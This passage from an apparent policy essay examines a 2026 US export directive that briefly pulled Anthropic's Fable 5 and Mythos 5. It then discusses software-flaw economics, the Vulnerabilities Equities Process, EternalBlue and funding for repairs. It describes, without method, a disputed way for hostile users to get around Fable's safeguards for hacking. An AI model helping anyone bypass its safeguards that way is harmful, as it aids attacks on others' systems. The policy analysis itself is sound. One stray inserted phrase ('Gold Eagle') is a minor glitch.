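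An order about foreigners had this effect because Anthropic could not quickly tell who was a foreigner. An internet address may show roughly where a customer is, but not their citizenship. People who use Claude through a business are even harder to identify, because many businesses build the model into their own software. If a bank's employees use Claude through an internal program, Anthropic receives requests from the bank and may know nothing about the person typing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that even automated tools could break such a rule if they sent a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

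Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The rule makes more sense for a secret design that an engineer could take home than for a model that hundreds of millions of people use over the internet. It also shut out any foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair the safeguards.

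Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Ten days earlier, Trump's order had made government review of such models voluntary. The Commerce Department then used a different power to restrict two of them by letter. If it relied on the main export control statute, passed in 2018, its decision was exempt from the usual court review of agency actions, though Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim.

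Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details and the government described its evidence only verbally. The company reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the weakness was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. Anthropic also said that its own teams and outside testers, including the US government, had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly.

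Anthropic also argued that a rule allowing officials to withdraw a model over any narrow weakness would stop almost every new release, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every attempt to get around its safeguards. This is persuasive if the weakness was as minor as Anthropic claimed. But the company had a lot of money at stake, and the government may have known something it did not want to put in a letter. An independent laboratory could have checked much of the disagreement by giving the same tasks to Fable and to older public models.

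### How access came back

The government first eased its restrictions on 26 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". In his letter, Lutnick credited the company with significant progress on the risks but left the restrictions on Fable in place. This was odd, because Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable, and it made sense only because officials had approved the customers who would use Mythos.

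Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were cleared. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but his statement left the technical standard unclear.

Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of weaknesses in models' safeguards, and on an agreed way to respond. These were the company's own commitments, and Wingrove and Metz could not establish what the government had required before the first clearance. But Anthropic had just lost its two best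 models for more than two weeks, so it made the testing offer under pressure.

According to a Politico report that Bove cites, the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Amodei had resisted. By contrast, OpenAI said on 26 June that, at the administration's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 as a preview to government-approved partners, with a wider release in the coming weeks.

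The government made a request of OpenAI rather than giving it an order, but it had shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival two weeks earlier, so OpenAI could not safely assume that a refusal would have no consequences. The directive therefore gave officials influence over a second company's release without any new law. It also shifted the choice of early users away from OpenAI, which would normally have picked its own preview partners.

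### What defenders lost

The June measures affected different groups for different lengths of time.

| Group | What it lost | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Public and business users of Fable 5, worldwide | Anthropic's best public model | About 18 days |
| More than 100 cleared American companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | 14 days, plus the time Anthropic needed to restore accounts |
| Other organizations due to use Mythos 5, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | About 18 days |
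| Customers outside OpenAI's approved group | Early use of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI expected a delay of weeks |

Defenders probably lost less than these periods suggest. Fable already passed most security requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout, so a company that used Fable to check its code for vulnerabilities was often getting its answers from Opus anyway. The directive also did not cover Mythos Preview, and Glasswing members had started moving from it to Mythos 5 only a few days earlier. Members that still had access to Mythos Preview may have been able to continue much of their work.

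The projects' engineers could also keep fixing flaws they already knew about. Glasswing's members had found far more flaws than volunteer maintainers could repair, so a pause in searching would have delayed repairs only slightly for many open-source projects. The loss would have been greater for a company that had just received access and had spare engineers ready to start.

Foreign defenders fared worst. Anthropic's June expansion included organizations in more than 15 countries, but the partial clearance of 26 June went to American companies and agencies. A foreign electricity company therefore had to wait longer than an American one, even if it ran the same equipment and had passed the same security checks. Governments that rely on American models for protection now know that the US government can cut off their access in an evening.

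Neither Wingrove and Metz nor Bove identifies an attack that the shutdown prevented or a break-in that it made possible. Either would be hard to prove. A hacker who failed to get around Fable's safeguards in June would have no reason to say so, and a hospital attacked in October is unlikely to know whether two more weeks with Mythos would have prevented the attack. At worst, a defender could do no useful work for 18 days and lost about 15 percent of a four-month head start, or 9 percent of a seven-month one, while developers of competing open-weight models lost no time.

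The Pentagon's blacklisting has lasted much longer. Contractors may not use Claude in their defence work, so they cannot use it to look for flaws in a military aircraft's software. They can use another company's model instead, so the damage depends on how much worse that model is at finding flaws. Glasswing's results suggest that different models find different flaws. If so, removing any good model leaves some flaws undiscovered.

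### Acting fast or following a process

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but in its June statement it asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute could specify who makes the decision, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal. The June directive did not meet most of these standards, because a department acted by letter without giving detailed reasons, and the company could only negotiate.

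The government's case for acting first is strongest when a weakness is real. Someone who found a way around a model's safeguards could share it with thousands of people in a few hours. Withdrawing the model later would not erase the attack programs it had already written. A public hearing could also reveal the method to everyone who attended. Some secrecy and speed would therefore be sensible even under a well-designed law.

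How long a shutdown should last depends on how quickly officials can find out whether it was justified. Suppose a serious weakness would do 20 times as much damage each day as a shutdown does, and officials initially think there is a 10 percent chance that the weakness is serious. The expected damage from leaving the model online is then twice the damage from shutting it down, so they should shut it down. If three days of testing reduce that chance to 2 percent, the expected damage from leaving it online falls to less than half that of the shutdown, and they should restore access. A process that takes months to begin would leave the model online too long, and one without a deadline could keep it offline after access should have been restored.

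Congress could allow an emergency stop that expires after three days unless the government gives the developer its evidence in writing and persuades a judge to extend the stop. The judge could hear sensitive details in private, with help from independent technical experts. Vetted defenders could keep their access unless the evidence showed that they had contributed to the problem. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department would have had to produce its evidence by 15 June or let the stop expire. Either Anthropic would have had the details it needed to repair the safeguards, or its customers would have had Fable back about two weeks sooner.

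## Whether companies and governments choose to defend

An organization that is able and permitted to protect other people may still decide not to. Companies often cannot charge everyone who benefits when they fix a flaw, and governments sometimes want to exploit the flaw themselves.

### Why companies repair too little

A repair to shared software is close to what economists call a public good, because people who pay nothing benefit as much as those who pay. Suppose 10,000 organizations use a free program with a serious flaw, and each expects to lose $500 if nobody repairs it. A repair would cost $100,000 and be worth $5 million to them in total, but it might never happen because no single organization would pay $100,000 to avoid losing $500.

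| Who might pay for the repair | What the payer could gain | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| One organization that uses the program | $500 | No |
| An AI developer with 100 of the users as customers | $50,000 | No |
| A cloud company with 500 of the users as customers | $250,000 | Yes |
| All 10,000 users together | $5 million | Yes |

The table assumes that customers pay the full value of their protection, which is generous. Even then, a company needs 200 of the users as customers to break even. A group of 200 users could also share the cost, but each user would be better off leaving the others to pay.

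Much real software is shared this way. The security firm Palo Alto Networks built an AI system called NOVA to search open-source projects for flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026), NOVA found 1,280 flaws in shared packages, and 4,141 cases where another program was exposed because it used a vulnerable package. The firm has not named the affected projects, so outsiders cannot check the figures. If they are right, repairing one package would protect about three other programs in the sample, and probably more outside it.

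Neglect also harms many people at once. Republic World's *AI-Discovered Bugs May Soon Trigger Fresh Disruptions, Cyber Experts Say* reports that in 2026 some governments took websites offline after flaws were found in PHP, a free programming language, because they feared that hackers would strike before they could update. PHP runs roughly 70 percent of the world's websites, but no single website owner had much reason to pay for a thorough search for its flaws.

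Finding flaws more cheaply does not help if nobody will pay to fix them. Researchers at the security firm Forescout used Claude models to examine ten pieces of networking software found in industrial and medical devices. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports that they confirmed 66 previously unknown flaws for at most $2,300 in model costs, or about $35 each, though people also spent some 80 hours checking the results. Some of the affected products no longer have a manufacturer to fix them. A manufacturer that still exists but has discontinued the device may earn more by selling a replacement than by fixing it.

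Companies have a stronger reason to repair products they still sell, but they may leave some flaws for later. In April 2026, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* reports that Microsoft fixed the most dangerous flaws first and planned to fix the moderate ones eventually, while the internal documents did not mention the low-severity ones. Prioritizing flaws this way is normal, and sensible when engineers are scarce. But Mythos can combine several flaws into one attack, so a flaw that looks minor on its own may still be useful to an attacker.

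### What pushes companies to do more

Frontier developers can improve their reputations by helping strangers. A company that wants officials to trust it with powerful models gains from protecting hospitals, and would suffer if its model helped someone attack one. Both considerations probably influenced Anthropic's decision to start Glasswing rather than sell Mythos to everyone. However, companies earn credit for what outsiders can see, and they can announce thousands of discoveries long before anyone knows how many users are safer.

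Security firms can also make money from protection. In *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42 says NOVA is meant to make shared software safer and to protect the firm's own customers. These aims are often compatible, but a firm that learns of a flaw early can protect its customers while everyone else waits for a fix, and this advantage is part of what it sells.

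Legal liability could motivate companies that care little about their reputation. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for losses, but a European Union directive covering products sold from 9 December 2026 makes producers liable when defective software injures someone, even if the producer was not careless. Failure to supply security updates can count as a defect. The directive exempts open-source software developed outside a business, so volunteers are not liable under it, but it gives nobody a new duty to help them. It also does not make an AI developer responsible for a flaw in someone else's program just because the developer's model could have found the flaw.

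Fear of regulation encourages companies to act together before governments make them. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, about 20 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites on 25 June. It gives important open-source projects a shared team to deal with security problems, and spreads the cost among companies that all depend on the same code. But an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* notes concerns that one form of cooperation, giving a defensive model only to selected companies, might break competition law.

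The owners of vulnerable systems also have to want protection. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Google finding that hackers had exploited only about 0.2 percent of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, so an owner who delays an update usually comes to no harm. But the same editorial cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that hackers were known to exploit, and the low overall rate of exploitation does not justify leaving those flaws unfixed.

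### Starlink in Ukraine

A company can begin to protect a country and then set its own limits on that protection. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Starlink kept hospitals, officials and soldiers online when other networks failed. SpaceX donated some of the equipment and service, and governments and other donors paid for much of the rest.

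In September 2022, Ukraine tried to attack Russian warships near Crimea with explosive sea drones that relied on Starlink. Coverage near the coast was already off, and Musk declined an urgent Ukrainian request to switch it on. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions on Crimea prevented him from offering service there without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch the coverage off, but Isaacson corrected this soon after newspapers printed the passage.

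The correction matters because refusing to extend a service is less serious than cutting off people who already depend on it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered service shut off in another area during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the autumn of 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, so the Crimean refusal is the better-supported example.

Ukraine saw an attack on Russia's fleet as self-defence, since Russia was using the ships against Ukrainian cities. Musk saw a risk of nuclear escalation. He may have been right to hesitate, and American law may have left him little choice. But Ukraine's commanders had planned an operation that depended on a service whose owner could refuse them that night. An electricity company that relied on a foreign AI developer during a cyberattack could face the same problem if it wanted to disable the attacker's computers as well as repair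 its own.

### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

Governments have a reason to leave some software flaws unfixed. If the National Security Agency tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, the fix protects American hospitals but also foreign spies who use Windows. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can use it to break into the spies' computers, but the hospitals stay exposed. Bruce Schneier sets out this choice in *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA* and argues that defence matters more.

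American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" means each agency's stake in the decision. The public rules, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favour disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

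An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the software's maker recommends whether to disclose it and sends it to the NSA, which handles the paperwork. The NSA has one working day to notify the other agencies, and those with a stake have five to agree or object. If they disagree, specialists have seven working days to seek a compromise. A board representing ten departments and agencies meets monthly to confirm agreed recommendations and vote on the rest. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council.

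If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw should tell the maker within seven working days where possible. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year. The board can also choose an option in between, such as telling certain organizations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or limiting how agencies may exploit it.

The board's regular members include the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA, but no health agency. Other agencies can join a discussion if they show that a flaw affects them. The rules exempt flaws that fall under certain agreements with partners or involve sensitive operations. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exemptions cover a few unusual cases or many important ones.

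The published results reveal little. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees US intelligence, states that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of them after reconsidering an earlier decision. It does not state how many flaws they kept secret. The intelligence agencies also do not record how many of the 39 were fixed, even though the process is meant to protect the public.

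Older figures suggest the NSA keeps fewer flaws than many people assume. The Century Foundation cites the agency's 2015 claim that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. Fortune (2016) reported that the researcher Jason Healey estimated the agency held dozens of flaws, not thousands. But a small collection can still be dangerous, since an agency would naturally keep the flaws most useful for breaking into computers.

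### EternalBlue and the 2020 Windows flaw

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. According to a Washington Post investigation, the agency used it for more than five years and gained exceptional intelligence, while some officials worried about what would happen if it leaked. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

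The WannaCry attack began on 12 May, 59 days after the fix came out. Palo Alto Networks puts the average time to install an update at 55 days, which helps explain why many computers were still vulnerable. The attack disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The NSA, which had kept the flaw secret, shares the blame with the attackers and the organizations that had not updated their machines.

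The Shadow Brokers had already shown that stolen tools could remain dangerous for years. Schneier (2016) writes in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the group's first release probably came from an NSA server hacked in 2013. If so, the thieves had up to three years to exploit flaws that the makers of the affected products could have been repairing.

The NSA made the opposite choice with a flaw in the way Windows checks digital certificates, which prove who made a program or runs a website. An attacker could forge a certificate to make a malicious program look as if it came from a trusted company. The NSA reported the flaw to Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 January 2020 and publicly credited the agency. Microsoft said it had seen no attacks that used the flaw. Researchers published working demonstrations of an attack within about two days, so computer owners had little time to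 install the fix.

The flaw threatened the American government's own computers, which gave the NSA a reason to disclose it. The NSA had also set up a new cybersecurity division a few months earlier and needed companies to trust it. The two cases show that the same agency may disclose a flaw or keep it secret, but they are too few to prove that it became more willing to disclose.

### When AI finds the flaw

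AI strengthens the argument for disclosure because it makes others more likely to find a secret flaw. A 2017 RAND study of a private collection of secret flaws estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of them within a year. If a flaw would cause $1 billion of damage once a hostile state found it, the expected damage from keeping it secret for a year is $57 million at RAND's rate. If AI raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, the expected damage would be $500 million, and the intelligence gained from the flaw would have to be worth far more to justify keeping the secret.

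AI could also make it cheaper for an agency to replace a flaw it disclosed. But disclosure protects nobody if the maker does not fix the flaw. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, says in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that the equities process is disappointing when officials warn a company and it shows no urgency. A maker with thousands of AI-generated reports may take months to reach the government's.

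The 2017 rules do not distinguish between flaws found by people and by software, so they appear to cover anything the NSA finds with Mythos, which it has tested on Microsoft's software, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. But the board could not give many such flaws proper attention in a monthly meeting. If the NSA found 1,000 a month and the board spent five minutes on each, every meeting would last about 83 hours.

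The White House order of 2 June 2026 created a national clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA's involvement, but it does not mention the equities process. Rapid7, a security company, has called for an update to the process. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, on the growing conflict between attack and defence. Neither proposal is government policy.

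Under the 2017 rules, a flaw that Anthropic reports directly to the maker stays outside the process because the maker already knows about it. The rules are less clear about flaws that a company reports to the clearinghouse first. They exempt researchers' findings that are intended for rapid disclosure, but they were not written for such a clearinghouse. A public promise that no agency will exploit the flaws it receives there or delay their disclosure would remove the doubt.

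Companies have other reasons to hesitate before using the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a tempting target for hackers. She also thinks the organization that handles the reports has too few analysts. But she thinks a service that removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government runs it well.

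Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser who now advises Anthropic, compares Glasswing to a private, almost multinational equities process. The comparison is useful because Anthropic now makes disclosure decisions that used to belong mainly to researchers and governments. Unlike the NSA, Anthropic does not spy on foreign networks, but its customers include agencies that do.

### The Franck Report

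People who build a capability for a state may have no say in how the state uses it. In June 1945, seven scientists working on the Manhattan Project in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island, and warned that a surprise attack would make a nuclear arms race harder to prevent.

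Franck took the report to Washington but failed to meet the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. A few days later, four senior scientists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, wrote that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Officials had therefore heard from scientists, but those who disagreed could not delay the decision. That has a good democratic justification, since nobody had elected Franck's group to decide how to fight a war. But many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb, and by June 1945 Germany had surrendered. Researchers who joined a government AI project to protect hospitals could likewise find their work used to support an attack. A private supplier can at least refuse new terms, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, though refusing hurt the company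 badly.

### Paying for protection

Governments can pay companies for protection that the market would not reward. Under Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, the government agreed in July 2020 to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine. Pfizer bore the risk of failure but knew it would have a buyer if the vaccine was authorized. The programme also helped fund development at other companies, including Moderna, before anyone knew whether their vaccines would work.

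A similar promise could apply to software. In the invented example above, an AI developer with 100 customers would lose $50,000 by making the repair. A public payment of $60,000 would turn that loss into a $10,000 profit and produce $5 million of protection. The government could pay part when the program's maintainers accepted the fix and the rest when most users had installed it, so companies would earn nothing for submitting long lists of unconfirmed flaws.

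Software repairs are harder to buy than vaccine doses because they vary more in difficulty and value. A contributor might also plant a flaw to collect the reward for fixing it. Paying only for fixes to code written before the programme began would prevent most of this. For discontinued devices, the government would do better to subsidize replacements. Advance purchases suit biological defence best, since a government can again order a vaccine or test and let companies decide how much AI to use in designing it.

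Public money could also go directly to the maintainers of shared software. *Policy Pulse* cites a mid-2026 VulnCheck estimate that maintainers would need about 2.4 years to clear the backlog on Anthropic's list at their current pace. To finish in six months, they would have to work almost five times as fast, even if no new reports arrived. VulnCheck notes that $1.5 million of Anthropic's cash donations went to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used projects. That amount would pay seven or eight engineers for a year at $200,000 each.

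Germany already funds open-source maintenance through its Sovereign Tech Agency. Trump's June order told officials to look for existing grant money to develop AI that detects flaws, but detection alone would lengthen the backlog of unfixed flaws. Paying maintainers is probably the best use of a small budget, because they know the code and can approve changes without persuading anyone else. Some maintainers, however, are volunteers who do not want a second job, so a fund would also have to pay experienced outsiders whom the maintainers trust.

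### Duties and promises made in advance

Disclosure duties help when a company or agency would rather stay silent. Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They must give a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72, and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. This duty begins only after an attack, which is too late to preserve a defender's head start. A stricter law could require AI developers to tell the software's maker about any serious flaw they confirm, with extra time when the maker cannot handle more reports.

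It also matters who receives reports of flaws. Since 2021, China has required companies to tell its industry ministry about flaws in their products within two days of learning of them. Western researchers suspect that the Chinese state uses some of those flaws for spying. If the United States required companies to report every flaw to a body that shared its records with the NSA, it would invite the same suspicion. Reporting flaws to the product's maker first would protect users sooner.

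Congress could also write the preference for disclosure into law, as Willcockson proposes in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. A president can now change the process without a vote. A statute could add a health agency to the board and require the board to publish how many flaws it keeps secret, grouped by age. An adversary could learn very little about any particular flaw from these numbers. The statute could also require agencies to check whether makers repair the flaws that the agencies disclose.

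Contracts can settle access before an emergency. In June 2023, the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, so the service no longer depended only on donations and Musk's goodwill. A hospital association could similarly buy the right to use a developer's best security model within 30 days of its first release to defenders, at a fixed price. The contract could require the developer to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing the service for commercial reasons, and state whether the hospitals may use the model against an attacker's computers.

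A small hospital could not negotiate such terms alone, but an association or government could negotiate them for hundreds of hospitals. The developer would still need the right to suspend an account that an intruder had taken over. A contract also cannot override the law. SpaceX could not have promised service in Crimea without American approval if sanctions forbade it, and no agreement with Anthropic would have kept a foreign hospital connected to Mythos 5 after the export directive of June 2026. Foreign buyers would need promises from both the developer and the US government, and might want a second supplier in another country in case either broke its promise.
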